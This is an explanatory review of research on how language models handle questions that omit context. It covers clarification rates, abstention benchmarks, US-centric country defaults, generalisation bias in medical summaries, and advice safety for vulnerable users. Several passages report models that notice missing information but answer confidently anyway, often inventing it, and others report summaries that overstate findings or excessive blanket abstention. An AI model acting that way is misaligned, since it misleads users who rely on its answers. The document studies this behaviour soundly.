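The models sought clarification far more often when information was missing, which is good evidence that they noticed many of the gaps. The rate was similar across all five models, between 31.7% and 35.9%. When they attempted an answer, they were wrong on 52.0% of incomplete questions, compared with 39.1% of complete ones.

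That comparison could mislead if the models tended to answer the harder questions and ask about the easier ones. Sadi and colleagues therefore looked at the 469 cases in which a model had answered both versions of the same question. The model was right on the complete version and wrong on the incomplete one in 97 cases, and the reverse was true in only 20. The size of the effect varied by model. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, but Nemotron's only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

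Only 27 of 471 attempts to answer an incomplete question (5.7%) stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The researchers found these by searching for particular wordings, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A user who read "probably Apache" would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model had identified which chief she meant.

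In this experiment, a model that names another chief's tribe is marked wrong, even if the answer is true of that chief, because the researchers had Geronimo in mind. Hiding his name was therefore bound to increase errors somewhat. The more telling result is that the models rarely identified the chief they were describing.

The deletions also make the questions artificial. People normally say "this chief" only after mentioning a chief. Without that earlier mention, "this" signals that something is missing, so the gap should be easier to notice than the one in "Is it cold?", which looks like a complete question. The experiment may therefore overstate how often models would notice more ordinary omissions.

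Other parts of the set-up have the opposite effect. Every prompt came with an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which leaves less room to state an assumption. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning settings available, or turned reasoning off. They did not vary these conditions, so the 33.7% cannot be adjusted to estimate the figure for everyday use.

The study's result also depends heavily on how replies are scored. The two human raters agreed closely, but both had marked requests for more information as wrong answers, or occasionally as correct ones. In a later audit, done partly with AI help, the researchers relabelled 238 replies to incomplete questions as clarifications or refusals. Those replies account for nearly all of the 33.7%, so under the original labels the models would have seemed almost never to ask for more information.

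### Does more reasoning help?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that reasoning models, which write working notes before answering, catch fewer of these gaps than other models. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed, alongside others that do. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of Prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took existing problems and removed everything before the final question.

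In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, when abstention was appropriate, than the ordinary chat models they were built from. The pairs were DeepSeek R1 Distill and Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were also worse at abstaining in mathematics and science, even though their extra training had made them more accurate on answerable questions in those subjects.

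Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the length of s1.1's notes from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer notes, the model was more accurate, but it abstained about as often on one set of problems and less often on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

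The model often expressed doubt in its notes but not in its final answer. In these cases, it had apparently noticed that information was missing but still gave a definite answer, often by inventing that information.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether models recognised that information was missing and whether they then abstained. An AI judge assessed recognition by reading each model's written reasoning. Before any special training, the models they tested abstained on between 18.6% and 41.4% of underspecified questions, although they did well on solvable ones.

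Gu and colleagues then trained two open models on problems with missing information, to encourage them to abstain. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it noticed the gap and still answered. For a version of DeepSeek R1, the figure was at least 12%. The difference between recognising and abstaining could be larger in models without this training.

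The models originally tested on AbstentionBench are now old, but a newer paper gives some support to its result on reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from an image and an instruction. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort again made models abstain less, and model size had little effect.

It is less clear how far this applies to "Is it cold?". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which also uses AbstentionBench, counts thirteen parts of the benchmark that omit a necessary premise and only two in which the user's intent has several readings. A word problem without its numbers has no useful answer, and the dog's owner could do harm by acting on a made-up answer. But someone asking about the weather may be happy with a sensible default.

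### How much information is enough?

Many questions lack more than one piece of information, so a model that asks a clarifying question may still answer too soon. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with MT-InfoSeek, a test of 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open ones.

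The researchers consider a problem complete when every situation that fits the known facts leads to the same answer, and underspecified otherwise. For an underspecified problem, k is the smallest number of extra facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. Suppose a player in a guessing game knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of identifying it, she needs to know whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough.

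The same definition works for everyday questions. At −30 °C, "Is it cold?" is complete because practically every asker would get the same answer. At 12 °C in July, "not especially" is a reasonable answer for someone who lives in Tromsø, but it is bad advice if she is about to plant tomatoes. The question leaves out both place and purpose, so k is at least 2.

In most of MT-InfoSeek, the model could request one fact at a time from a fixed list and decide after each reply whether to ask again or answer, so it is possible to check exactly whether the model had enough information when it stopped. Counting correct answers would not show this, because a model can answer correctly without enough information. In MediQ, a set of medical cases, one 30-billion-parameter model answered about 60 to 70% correctly from the incomplete description alone.

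Huang and colleagues report that models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but underestimated how much was missing. In logic problems that lacked two facts, the models guessed that too few were missing about four times as often as they guessed too many. Telling them the correct number helped only slightly, because they still struggled to work out which facts they needed. They also often stopped asking before they had enough information. They solved the logic problems when given all the missing facts, so their difficulty with those problems was in gathering information.

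Models could usually recover from a poor opening question. Those whose second question uncovered a needed fact ended up with enough information nearly as often as those that had started well. Models also usually did better when they could read each reply before asking the next question than when they had to ask everything at once. In the medical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got all the information it needed, because one finding determines which test is relevant next.

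The rules of MT-InfoSeek invite models to ask questions, so it measures how well they ask, not whether they would ask unprompted. Its finding that models usually recognise when a question is incomplete is therefore compatible with the tests by Su and Cardie, in which models asked almost no clarifying questions.

Asking a relevant question does not guarantee a better answer either. *FinInteract* (2026) tested models on ambiguous finance questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o nearly always asked about the right kind of ambiguity. But in a preliminary test of seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, only Gemini 3.5 Flash did clearly better when it could also interact with a simulated user than when it could only search. The test used 50 questions per condition, so it could easily have missed modest gains.

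### Why the rates differ

The studies report very different rates partly because they removed different things and counted different replies.

| Study | What the questions lacked | Replies that counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | A detail such as the year, country or version | Any clarifying question, even alongside an answer | 0.2–4.9% |
| Sadi and colleagues | The person or thing the question was about | A clarifying question or refusal, with no answer | 31.7–35.9% |
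| Gu and colleagues, before special training | Information needed for a unique answer | Any reply that declined to commit to an answer | 18.6–41.4% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Varied by dataset | Any abstention, including caveats and partial answers | Near zero to nearly 100% |

The reply "Yes, if you're used to the tropics, as I'm assuming" could count as an abstention under AbstentionBench's definition because it contains a caveat. In the other studies, it would probably count as an answer. Su and Cardie would record "Yes, but where are you?" as a clarifying question, while Sadi and colleagues would record it as an attempted answer.

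Sadi and colleagues found far more requests for clarification even though their definition excluded replies that also gave an answer, so scoring doesn't explain the difference. Their newer models may explain some of it, but the questions probably matter too. A model can answer "Who played Annie?" by picking one of a few well-known films, but "Of which tribe was this chief?" gives it no obvious chief to assume. If this explanation is right, models ask least when they have a plausible default, as they do for questions like "Is it cold?", where several are available.

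Models also differ in how readily they abstain in general. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. In one condition, the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so the questions lacked a correct option rather than context. With the correct option present, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for OpenAI's Astra, with the Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%. Removing the correct option raised the rates by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically reliable for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

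Astra's high rate therefore reflects general caution more than an ability to spot the missing answer. Any study of incomplete questions has the same problem unless it also reports what models do with complete ones. The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested did fairly well on that comparison. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of incomplete questions and 1.7% of complete ones.

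## Which country or group do models assume when the question names none?

When a model answers an incomplete question without asking for more information, its answer depends on a default assumption. Defaults about the country are the easiest to check, because many everyday questions have different answers in different countries and anyone can look them up. If a model answers "911" when someone asks for the national emergency phone number, it has assumed a country that uses 911, even if it doesn't name one.

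### An American answer to a question in another language

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions that name no country, on topics such as the drinking age, the currency, the shape of a stop sign and the start of the fiscal year. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 locales, which makes 2,156 answers. A country counts once per language, so the United States appears under both English and Spanish. The wording is neutral. The Hebrew version, for example, uses the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would reveal that the question was about Israel. The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, without further instructions.

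To measure how far the models lean towards the United States, they calculated

US bias = observed frequency of the US answer − expected frequency of the US answer

The observed frequency is the share of replies that include the US answer. The expected frequency allows for coincidence, since the US answer is sometimes correct elsewhere too. LocQA lists 21 as the drinking age in Indonesia, for example, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may not be thinking of America at all. If the US answer to a question is correct in 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, its expected frequency for that question in Spanish is 5/20, or 0.25. The researchers averaged these figures over the questions and then over the 11 languages other than English. Across all the models, the result was about

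0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24

The US answer appeared in half of the replies, about twice as often as if each reply had given the answer for one randomly chosen locale. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The bias was strongest for questions about the state and its infrastructure, where the US answer appeared in 40.6% of replies, compared with an expected 10.3%. For questions about law, the gap was only about 5 percentage points.

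A reply can include the US answer in several ways, and some are much worse for the user than others.

| What the reply did | Example | Average share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Added the US answer to the correct local one | A question in Korean about the international phone code gets the codes for Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5% |
| Preferred the US answer among several valid ones | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain | 8.7% |
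| Replaced the local answer with the US one | A question in French about when the constitution was signed gets the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Used the US as a point of comparison | A question in Spanish about verb forms gets an answer about Spanish and a comparison with English | 1.4% |

Only the third kind clearly leaves the user with no local answer. The Korean reply began by saying that the code depends on the user's location. That is a fairly good conditional answer, yet it raises the model's bias score. The "911" reply might reflect a preference for Mexico, the most populous Spanish-speaking country, rather than for the United States. The score of 0.24 is therefore better evidence of how prominent American answers are than of how often people get the wrong country's answer.

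Mor-Lan and colleagues found no answer they could match to a locale in 18.2% of replies. This share ranged from 5% to 51% between models, and models that gave fewer concrete answers tended to have lower bias scores. When the researchers left those replies out, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

### Large countries and small ones

LocQA also compares countries that share a language. For each country, the researchers divided its answers' share of matches by the share expected from the dataset. A score above 1 means the models favoured that country. In Spanish, they favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored low.

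Countries with more speakers of the language generally scored higher, but the score rose with the logarithm of the number of speakers. Each tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a rise of only 0.19, so a country with 100 million speakers would score 0.38 higher than one with 1 million. The logarithmic curve explained 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for a straight line.

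Mor-Lan and colleagues found a looser match to population than their name for the models, "demographic probability engines", suggests. A program that guessed countries in proportion to their populations would favour Mexico over Honduras far more heavily than the models do. Population also explains less than half of the variation, at least on this measure.

To see how training affects these preferences, the researchers compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Every prompt began with three simple examples, such as "What is 2+2?", so the base models would keep to the format. In every model family, the instruction-tuned version had a higher US bias. It also tended to give more even treatment to countries that share a language.

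Both changes may occur because instruction-tuned models list more answers. Models with larger increases in the number of answers also had larger increases in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). The link between more answers and more even treatment was weaker and could be due to chance. So instruction tuning seems to make models more likely to mention several countries, usually including the United States, and may not make them more likely to mistake a French speaker for an American. A user in Mali who got the answers for France, Canada and the United States would learn that the answer varies by country, but would not get the answer for Mali.

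### What changes when the question supplies the missing fact

The researchers repeated the test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among the models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors. This doesn't mean that they gave the US answer more often, because they also made fewer errors. For example, if one model gives the US answer in 10 of its 100 errors and a better one does so in 5 of its 20, the share rises from 10% to 25% even though the number of US answers falls by half.

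Stating the location made a dramatic difference in a test by Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*. They wrote or adapted 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on some fact about the user, such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. For requests that depended on location, four models gave a suitable answer about 10% of the time when they knew nothing about the user. When the prompt included the location, they succeeded 99.7% of the time, so they had the necessary knowledge. (Inferring the location from an earlier conversation was harder, with about 83% success.)

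The 10% figure makes the models look worse than they were, because they had no way to know where the user was, and a general answer or a clarifying question would often have counted as a failure too. Okite and colleagues' more revealing finding is that in most replies the models assumed a Western setting, often the United States, rather than pointing out that the location was missing or asking for it.

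The answers to these requests also show what models assume about the user. When the models did not know that a user was a teenager, they recommended suitable films and programmes only 11 to 19% of the time, which suggests that they assumed the user was an adult. Knowing the user's age raised this only to 23 to 55%, so the models were also bad at choosing suitable films. Without any background information, their answers suited the user about a quarter of the time when the request depended on religion, such as what to put on nachos. Their answers were suitable 74% of the time when the request depended on a health condition, apparently because the models gave cautious advice that suits a wide range of people.

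### Language as a clue to which law applies

The answers to questions about taxes, benefits or employment rights depend on the legal system, and the user's language may be the only clue to which one applies. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (June 2026) tested how models use that clue. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Mandarin Chinese, and gave them to four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered every prompt three times, once with no further instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator recorded which country each of the 2,520 replies assumed, without knowing which model had written it.

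The table averages the results over all seven models for two of these conditions.

| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, one answer only | 75% | 1% | 16% | under 1% | 8% |
| Chinese, none | 1% | 51% | under 1% | 12% | 36% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2% | 53% | 1% | under 1% | 43% |

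In English, most replies did not commit to one country until the models were told to give a single answer. The share based on US rules then tripled. In Chinese, about half of the replies used China's rules with or without the instruction. The instruction mostly replaced comparisons between countries with general statements.

All seven models were more likely to use Chinese rules for Chinese prompts and US rules for English ones, so the developer's nationality alone cannot explain the pattern. When the models had to give one answer in English, those from Chinese developers used US rules more often (81.1%) than those from American developers did (69.6%).

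Wang and Suresh measured the answers that users of each language would receive, but differences between those answers may not come only from the language. Translation can change what a phrase suggests, and the companies may add hidden instructions. The prompts were also headings rather than questions. People who need help would often include more detail, such as the name of a form or government agency, which would probably reveal the country.

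### Where the American default comes from

The most direct evidence about training data concerns spelling and vocabulary. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British forms and counted how often each form appeared in text used to train models. American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections they examined, and in all 21 public datasets for later stages such as instruction tuning and preference training. American forms made up 76% of the nearly 29 million occurrences in those 21 datasets.

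The imbalance also appears in the models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, which generally needed more tokens for the British forms. To control for token count, Nayeem and Rafiei compared pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in the regional form. All ten models they tested gave the American versions a higher probability on average. The difference was larger in models that had been through further training than in their base versions. That training may have strengthened the preference, but the comparison does not show which part of it was responsible.

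When ten models answered questions in English, between 66% and 79% of their replies were more American than British, according to an automated classifier. The figure for the pretraining text, measured the same way, was similar, at 72% to 80%. When the models were asked for British English, between 30% and 70% of replies were still more American than British, with the smallest models especially likely to keep using American English.

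Spelling is only indirect evidence about facts and customs, since a page in American English can describe the British tax system, but the same imbalance could easily affect both. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" tend to appear near the names of American agencies, and their Chinese equivalents near Chinese institutions. A model trained on such text would associate each language with a legal system even if nobody intended it to. They also suggest that American raters and product teams may strengthen the default, though their study tested neither explanation. Benchmarks written for American users could also strengthen it.

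Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, looked for a default inside three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B). They wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do. The expected answer for Indonesia is to put the present aside and open it later.

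When the question named no country, the models' advice matched local customs 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Like the location test in LUCid, this suggests that much of the problem comes from what the models assume, although the remaining gap may reflect weaker knowledge of some countries.

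The researchers also recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, just before the first word of each answer. They compared the activations with and without a sentence naming the country. In all three models, naming the United States changed them least. Arif and colleagues conclude that a model given no country already behaves much as if it had been told "United States". Very common country names might instead cause smaller changes whatever the default is. But the size of the change also predicted how much naming a country improved the advice, even with the five English-speaking countries excluded, which supports their interpretation. All the prompts were in English, so the experiment can't show whether the same default applies in other languages.

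*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) suggests that models' lean towards American values often doesn't carry over from English to other languages. The study had six models from Google and OpenAI imagine the opinions of ten random people on various topics, then compared the results with international surveys of people's values. In English, all six models were closer to American values than to those of English speakers in general. Five were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. More capable models were not reliably less biased. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their answers were much less consistent than people's. Even so, the Portuguese results are hard to reconcile with a single American default in every language.

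### Is the likeliest country a reasonable guess?

Assuming that the user is in the United States can be reasonable. If most people who ask about taxes in English live there, an answer about US taxes helps most of them, and a clarifying question would delay everyone for the benefit of a minority. The assumption is also reasonable when a wrong guess is obvious and harmless. For example, an Australian who reads that the national currency is the US dollar will notice the mistake at once.

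The argument depends on who is asking, which none of these studies measured. Data on where a language's speakers live is a poor substitute. Most Chinese speakers live in China, but a chatbot that is unavailable there would get its questions in Chinese mainly from people elsewhere. Some of them might want to know about Chinese law, but many would need the rules of the country they live in.

The likeliest country may also fail to supply the likeliest correct answer. For a given answer,

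share of users served = total share of users in countries where that answer is correct

Suppose that 40% of people who ask about the drinking age in English live in the United States, 10% live in Canada, and the other 50% are spread across Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The United States is by far the most common country, but "21" is right for only 40% of users, while "18" is right for at least 50%, because the last five countries share that limit. If the goal is to be right for the most users, the model should answer "18".

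Assuming the United States is hardest to defend in the LocQA replies that gave American facts to people writing in languages other than English. A person who asks in French when the constitution was signed is unlikely to mean the US Constitution. Defaulting to France is easier to defend, but it still overlooks users in Haiti and Mali, who may mean their own country's constitution.

Even an accurate guess about the most common user fails the same people every time. Suppose a service has 60% of its users in the United States and 40% in Australia, and they ask questions whose answers differ between the two countries. Always giving the American answer is right 60% of the time, but the Australians get the wrong drinking age, emergency number and tax year. Choosing a country at random in proportion to its number of users would be fairer, because both groups would get some of the wrong answers,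 but it would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

Some of the people who lose out are also less able to notice the error. Wang and Suresh point to immigrants, international students and others who write in one language but live in a country where most people speak another. They may not know enough about the local institutions to recognise that an answer describes the wrong ones. People who write in their country's main language can also get answers meant for another country. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season that accountants were correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

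A model can still default to the most likely country, but all of this is a good reason to state the assumption, as in "In the US, it's 21".

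## What goes wrong when an answer omits the population or purpose it holds for?

An Australian who gets the American emergency number has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Readers are less likely to notice that an answer about a blood test or a medicine applies only to people of another sex, age or state of health, because every sentence in it may be true for some people.

### Normal for whom?

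Laboratories print a reference range beside most blood test results to show whether a value is unusual. To set the range, a laboratory measures a group of healthy people and usually takes the values that cover the central 95% of them. About 5% of healthy people therefore fall outside it by design. If a healthy person has 20 unrelated tests, the probability that at least one result falls outside its range is

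1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Test results tend to vary together, which lowers the chance that a healthy person gets at least one out-of-range result. Even so, a chatbot will worry many healthy people if it calls such a result "abnormal" without mentioning that each test's normal range excludes 5% of the healthy population.

The range also depends on who belongs to the reference group. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is typically higher in men than in women. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines anaemia as a level below 130 grams per litre in men and below 120 in women who are not pregnant. So the answer to "Is 125 normal?" depends on the person's sex. WHO also adjusts these thresholds for altitude and smoking.

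Suppose a laboratory uses a single normal range for men and women, although healthy men average 150 and healthy women 135, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A value of 125 is lower than about 99% of the men's values but only 84% of the women's. In a mixed group with equal numbers of each, about 8% of people would have values below 125. A range that excludes only the lowest 2.5% of that group would include 125, so the laboratory would tell a man with a very low level for a man that he was normal.

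A value inside the range isn't necessarily healthy either, because the range describes what is common. If most adults in a country have cholesterol high enough to raise their risk of heart disease, that level will count as normal in a range based on those adults. To decide whom to treat, doctors use separate limits based on risk.

The cut-offs for body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, raise a similar problem. WHO's international cut-offs are 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. In 2002, WHO convened experts to consider whether these suited Asian populations. Their report, published in *The Lancet* in 2004, concluded that many Asian people had a high risk of type 2 diabetes and heart disease at a BMI below 25. But the BMI at which risk became noticeable varied from 22 to 25 between Asian populations, and the BMI for high risk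 varied from 26 to 31.

The experts therefore kept the international categories and added further points, including 23 and 27.5, at which health authorities might act. A woman of Indian descent who asks whether a BMI of 24 is healthy could get a plain "yes" based on the international categories and never learn that she is above one of these points. Telling every Asian user that the limit is 23 would help some of them, but it would hide the differences that made the experts reluctant to set a new cut-off.

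### How sure is sure enough?

Purpose can matter as much as population. A kitchen scale accurate to within 5 grams is good enough for 500 grams of flour but useless for 3 grams of yeast. The purpose also changed the threshold in the gardener's question about the cold. Purpose can also change how much evidence someone needs before answering.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient calls for much more confidence than accepting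 that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He concluded that scientists have to make value judgements in their role as scientists. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

The same reasoning applies to a host who asks, "Are these biscuits nut-free?" Let p be the probability that they are, L the loss if a "yes" is wrong, and W the loss if a "no" is wrong. "Yes" has the lower expected loss when

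(1 − p) × L < p × W, or equivalently p > L / (L + W)

Suppose the label and recipe make it 98% likely that some biscuits are nut-free, and a guest asks whether they are. A wrong "no" wastes some biscuits, a harm we can count as 1. For a guest who merely dislikes nuts, the harm of a wrong "yes" might be 5, so "yes" needs a probability above 5/6, or about 83%. For a guest with a severe allergy, the harm might be 10,000, so "yes" needs a probability above 99.99%. The evidence and the meaning of "nut-free" are the same for both guests, but 98% is enough only for the guest who dislikes nuts.

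The best-known reply to Rudner is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who have to act weigh the consequences. He also pointed out that people may use one hypothesis in many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit every decision. On this view, the host should hear "98%, going by the label" and decide what to do for each guest.

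Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that saying the probability is 98% means accepting another hypothesis, that 98% is the right figure, and someone must decide that the evidence for it is good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 98% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. The disagreement still matters to scientists, who must decide when to stop checking and publish.

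For a chatbot, Jeffrey's advice works only if the stated probability is trustworthy and the user knows what to do with it. A host who has forgotten about a guest's allergy may well read "98%" as "yes". An answer such as "Probably, but don't rely on that for anyone with an allergy" is less precise about the biscuits but much more useful, because it identifies the purpose for which the evidence is too weak.

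### Summaries that are broader than the study

Medical studies test particular treatments on particular patients for a limited time, and a summary can leave out those limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including 4,300 of abstracts from science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary could go further than the original. It could turn a result about a specific group into a "generic", a statement such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" that does not say how many people or cases it covers. It could also put a past result into the present tense or turn a finding into a recommendation.

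One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their BMI. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary kept the population but omitted the dose and duration, and it added the word "safe", which isn't in the original conclusion.

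The table shows how often the six newer models broadened a conclusion when they summarised 100 medical abstracts in March 2025.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

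Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when asked. Setting the temperature to 0 rather than 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee report no statistically significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for this kind of work. Claude did better than most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still broadened 22 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed only two, which suggests some tendency to generalise.

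People overgeneralise too, so the researchers compared how 100 medical articles were summarised by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and by experts writing for the medical newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Those experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

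These figures overstate how often the models dropped the population, because changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a conclusion even if the summary still names the patients. In one example, DeepSeek made this change in a sentence about weight-loss surgery but kept the phrase "adults with obesity". The researchers did not assess whether the broader claims were true or whether any reader acted on them.

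No published study seems to have repeated this test on the models of 2026. A related experiment on two later models suggests that the problem may persist. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people rate 18 scientific conclusions, and asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions 50 times each. One question was how widely a conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

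Biomedical researchers rated generics about half a point lower than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than laypeople and DeepSeek half a point higher. A researcher who writes a generic such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands, and a model that repeats the sentence without the study's details doesn't correct the difference.

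Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek, like most people, usually preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Neither model had to summarise a real study, so their actual summaries may not match these preferences.

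### One piece of advice, several users

When advice omits whom it applies to, someone it doesn't fit may follow it. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Contextualized Evaluations* that the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may depend on whether the asker is pregnant or has high blood pressure.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much such facts change how safe an answer appears. They wrote general health and finance questions, inspired by Reddit posts, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, large debts, a chronic illness and little support from others.

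Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. Without a profile, the answers typically scored 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was slightly too low. For users in between, the score fell by about a point for health advice and hardly at all for financial advice.

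The scores may have dropped only because a judge who has read about someone's debts and illnesses can think of more ways for advice to go wrong. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and they caution against relying on the exact numbers. Still, scores for highly vulnerable users fell with all three models and in both subjects, and a safety test that never specifies the user could easily miss this.

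The models were also tested with one, three or five facts from the profile added to the question, so that they could adapt their answers. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Not knowing about the user therefore explains only part of the gap, although the models never saw a full profile.

The choice of facts made no significant difference. Professionals ranked the facts by their importance for safe advice, and ordinary users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for finance. People seem to have a good idea of what matters when shown a list, but may not think of it when typing a question.

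A chatbot with access to earlier conversations could in principle fill in some of the missing facts. But in tests by Okite and colleagues, even recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave suitable answers at most about half the time when the relevant fact was somewhere in a long history of chats on other subjects.

The problem affects advice on privacy, safety and security as well as health and money. *HelpBench* (2026) tested leading models on those three subjects and found that one in ten answers contained potentially problematic or harmful advice. Often the answer took too little account of the context.

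### Do models ask about the missing facts?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used test of health advice that gives credit for asking. It contains 5,000 invented conversations, each with a list of criteria written by doctors. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and

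score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Negative scores count as zero. One of the benchmark's seven themes, "context-seeking", covers whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them.

The criteria reward asking for context only when it is needed. In one conversation, a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting rapidly worse. A reply could earn 5 points for calling for emergency help early and 5 for staying relevant without asking for unnecessary context. The reply that Ravichandran and colleagues describe earned only the second 5, so it scored 5 out of 10. In an emergency, a model that stops to ask about the patient's history may do more harm than one that makes an assumption.

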